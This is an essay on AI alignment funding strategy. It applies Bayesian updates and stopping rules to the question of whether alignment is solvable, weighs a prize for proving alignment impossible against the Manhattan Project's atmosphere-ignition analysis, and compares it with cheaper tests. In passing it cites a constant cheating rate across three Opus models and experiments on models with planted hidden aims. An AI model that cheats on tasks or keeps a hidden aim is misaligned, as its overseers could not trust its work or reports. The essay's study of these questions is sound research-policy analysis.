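A funder already has one free source of information, which is that nobody has solved alignment yet. Let s be her credence, before anyone tried, that alignment is solvable in principle. Let F be the chance that the effort so far would have succeeded if it is. There are two ways to end up without a solution. Either alignment is impossible, which has a chance of 1 − s, or it is possible and people haven't managed it yet, which has a chance of s(1 − F). Together these come to 1 − sF, so

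new credence = s(1 − F) / (1 − sF)

Someone who started at 90% should drop to 82% after a failure if F is 0.5, and to 47% if F is 0.9. The calculation is easier in odds, because failure multiplies the odds by 1 − F. A credence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, which become 4.5 to 1 in the first case and 0.9 to 1 in the second.

In his essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt says this kind of update requires that people would have recognised success. That is doubtful for alignment, because somebody may already have published a method that would work on a superintelligence, and nobody could confirm it today. F should therefore be the chance of a success that people would have recognised. The funder also has to avoid counting the same failures twice. If her 90% is what she believes today, knowing how the field has done, she has already made the update.

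### Judging F for a young field

Cotton-Barratt's model gives a rough value for F. If difficulty is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y, and people have spent z, then

F = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

With invented figures of $10 million for x, $100 billion for y and $1 billion for z, F is 0.5. But F depends heavily on x, the lowest plausible cost. Cotton-Barratt points out that a problem may combine a part of unknown difficulty with a predictable part that must be paid for regardless, and failure before that part is paid for is no evidence that the problem is unsolvable. Perhaps nobody can align a superintelligence without first experimenting on models not far below it. If that puts x at $500 million, F is only 0.13, and failure lowers a 90% credence that alignment is solvable to just 89%.

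F is probably small for the claim that some buildable superintelligence would be aligned. The field was tiny until recently, much of its early work was theory about systems unlike today's, and the systems that matter don't exist yet. F is larger for narrower claims. For instance, the cheating rate did not change across three successive Opus models, which counts against the training methods Anthropic used, but only slightly against alignment as a whole.

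Time alone is a poor guide to F. Mathematicians found general formulas for equations of the third and fourth degree in the sixteenth century, then spent more than 250 years looking for a fifth-degree formula. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula exists using only arithmetic and roots. Fermat's last theorem went unproved for even longer before mathematicians found a proof.

### When to stop trying

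The same quantities give a rule for when to stop. Divide research into stages, and let h be the chance that the next stage succeeds if alignment is solvable. Let V be how much better a solution is than the best option without one, and C the good that the stage's money and staff would do elsewhere. Another stage is worthwhile as long as

s × h × V > C

so the funder should stop when her credence s falls below C / (h × V).

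With the payoffs above, V is 40. If h is 20% and C is 2 points (both invented), she should stop when s falls below 25%. Each failed stage multiplies the odds by 0.8, so if s starts at 90%, she would stop after the fifteenth failure.

Long before that, she should start to prefer a long delay to continuing AI development. People can't solve alignment in time unless it is solvable, so the delay is worth more once s is below 60%, which happens after the ninth failure at the latest. From the ninth failure to the fifteenth, the best policy is to hold back more capable systems and keep doing the research.

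The rule covers only the next stage. If that stage can't succeed by itself but would help a later one succeed, she should judge the two together. If researchers try their best ideas first, h falls over time and she should stop sooner. A new idea or a much better research agent raises h, so work she rightly abandoned may be worth starting again.

A reader of Cotton-Barratt's essay described an engineer who sees a 25% chance that a bridge design is possible, and whose estimate would fall below 10% if she worked on it for a certain time without success. This implies an F of at least two thirds. The reader concluded that starting such a project is mostly a way of getting information. The engineer doesn't have to commit to the full time a solution might take, because she can give up if the odds get too low. Long shots therefore take less time than they seem to, provided that people do stop. Writing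 down h and the stopping point before work begins makes it harder to invent reasons for one more stage.

### A prize for proving that alignment is impossible

One proposal is to offer a prize of perhaps $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible. Its author compares this to the Manhattan Project scientists' calculation of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. If the danger had been real, discovering it in time could have let countries secure the world's uranium and watch for enrichment plants. Without the calculation, the first test would have killed everyone. The author argues that a proof about alignment would similarly give governments a reason to stop AI companies, and that a failed search might still teach people something about how to align AI.

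People who discussed the proposal had three main objections. The first is that no proof would cover every approach, because a proof has to start from assumptions about what an AI system is, for instance that it never stops learning. A chief executive could tell a senator that the company's system is different. The author accepted this and planned to work backwards from such an exchange. Nobody has found a way around the objection, which also applies to the existing theorems about checking arbitrary programs.

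Developers might also ignore the proof that safety can't be proven. Those most likely to cause a disaster would probably launch a system without a proof of safety anyway, if they felt 99.9% sure it was safe. A government that required mathematical proof before any launch would already have stopped them.

The last objection is that nobody should build a superintelligence until somebody knows how to align it, whether or not a method exists. This is right for anyone whose credence is below 60% in the example, since they should already prefer delay and a proof would not change that. The proof would matter to people above 60%, but they are also the most likely to dispute its assumptions.

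Even a theorem that everybody accepts may not settle policy. In the 1950s the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that, under strict conditions, there are prices at which supply equals demand in every market at once. Some people took the theorem as support for markets, and others took its strict conditions as a reason to distrust them.

An impossibility proof would also not apply to most of the danger. Suppose 5 percentage points of the 30% chance that people won't solve alignment in time come from cases where no aligned superintelligence could exist. In the other 25, a solution exists but people don't find or use it soon enough. Even a search certain to find the proof would be worth at most 5% × 60, or 3 points. If the search had a one-in-ten chance of finding it, and the government had a one-in-two chance of acting on it, the value would be at most 0.15 points.

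Several people wanted the prize to also reward a proof that alignment is possible, and the author agreed. That would be fairer, but ruling out impossibility would raise the government's credence only from 70% to about 74%, and the government was going to continue anyway.

### What happened with the atmosphere

*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) traces the fear to a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, where the physicist Edward Teller worried that a bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, releasing energy that would make more of them fuse. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled that summer to discuss it with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. They concluded that they needed more experiments to be sure. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that a chain reaction was very unlikely, but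 nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

The scientists tested the first bomb in July 1945 without that measurement. Teller and two colleagues wrote their report on the question the following year. They compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. Although they deliberately exaggerated how easily nitrogen fuses, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rates with an accelerator built for the purpose and found that fusion was even less likely than the report had assumed.

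In a popular version of the story, Compton agreed to go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. According to the magazine Nautilus, this comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, and Bethe called the claim nonsense. Bethe also dismissed the danger itself, saying he "didn't believe it from the first minute". Nautilus dates Oppenheimer's trip to July 1943, but 1942 fits better with the Berkeley meeting.

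This history supports making an early estimate, since the physicists' estimate took a few people little time and addressed the worst possible outcome. It gives less support to searching for an impossibility proof. Teller and his colleagues could bound the danger because they had one main reaction to consider and understood the forces involved. There is no comparable equation for weighing what makes an AI system misaligned against what keeps it aligned. Their calculation also showed that the bomb was safe in this respect, whereas the prize is for a proof of danger. A closer parallel would be for a developer to show, on pessimistic assumptions, that a new system can't cause a catastrophe. The physicists also had to reconsider the safety margin as bombs became up to a thousand times more powerful, and a safety argument for one AI model may likewise not hold for the next.

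Because the answer was reassuring, nobody learned how governments would have responded to a frightening one. Germany offers a hint, since Nautilus reports that its physicists could not clearly assure the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that a chain reaction would stop, and that this displeased Hitler. But the main reason Germany never seriously pursued a bomb was that its scientists doubted they could deliver one in time to affect the war.

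Securing the uranium would not have worked forever either. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) writes that the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, but that low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control in the long run. A warning would have gained time, but people would still have needed a lasting way to stop each other. Ord treats the bomb's history as a source of useful hints about a similar situation, but not as an exact guide.

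### Cheaper ways to find out

Some sources of information cost less than a general proof and are more relevant to whether people will solve alignment in time, but their value still depends on the right people believing them.

| Source | What would be bad news | Who would have to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility proof | A valid proof whose assumptions fit the systems that companies are building | Governments, and the companies that would otherwise dispute the assumptions |
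| Tests designed to fail if alignment is hard | Standard training leaves a planted hidden aim in place, or reviewers miss planted errors | The company deciding whether to train or release the next model |
| Forecasts recorded in advance | Results that optimists had said were unlikely | Optimists and pessimists, who have to agree beforehand on what would count |
| Independent evaluation | Outsiders find dangerous faults that the company missed or played down | Governments, investors and rival companies |

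A good test is one that a misaligned system would probably fail. Ordinary audits don't meet this standard, but the experiments Hubinger recommends, on models with a planted hidden aim, come closer. Their results apply to a real superintelligence only if planted aims resemble those that arise naturally, and optimists will deny that resemblance unless they have agreed to it beforehand.

Recorded forecasts help with this and cost almost nothing. Suppose a team writes down that its method has a 60% chance of removing a planted aim if methods of that kind can work at all. If the method fails, everyone who accepted that figure should multiply their odds that such methods can work by 0.4, so someone who was 90% confident should drop to 78%. Without a recorded figure, the team can say afterwards that it never expected much. Forecasts made by only one side of the debate are less useful, because the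 other side can reject the terms.

Independent evaluation is most useful when people distrust whoever ran the test. A company's leaders may believe their own staff, but a government has little reason to rely on a company's reassurance about a product the company wants to sell. Evaluators also need enough access to find what the company missed. METR could find gaps in Anthropic's reasoning from the written report alone, but it could not find faults in Anthropic's models that way.

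Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the test worth 9 points has a 50% chance of producing its result in time, and that the government then has a 30% chance of acting on it. The test is now worth 1.35 points. That is still nine times as much as the search for a proof, so the search would be the better purchase only if it cost less than a ninth as much. If having independent evaluators run the test doubled the chance that the government acted, the test's value would rise to 2.7 points. Paying for evaluators whom the government trusts would then do as much good as adding a second, unrelated test worth 1.35 points.

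These figures also give a rough limit on spending. In the bell-curve model of difficulty with a spread of 1.5, somebody with a 70% credence would need to increase the field's effort by about 14% to raise the chance of success by 1.35 percentage points. The test is worth funding if it costs less than that 14% increase. If nobody with the power to delay would act on the result, the test has no value for that decision, and the funder should fund alignment research instead.
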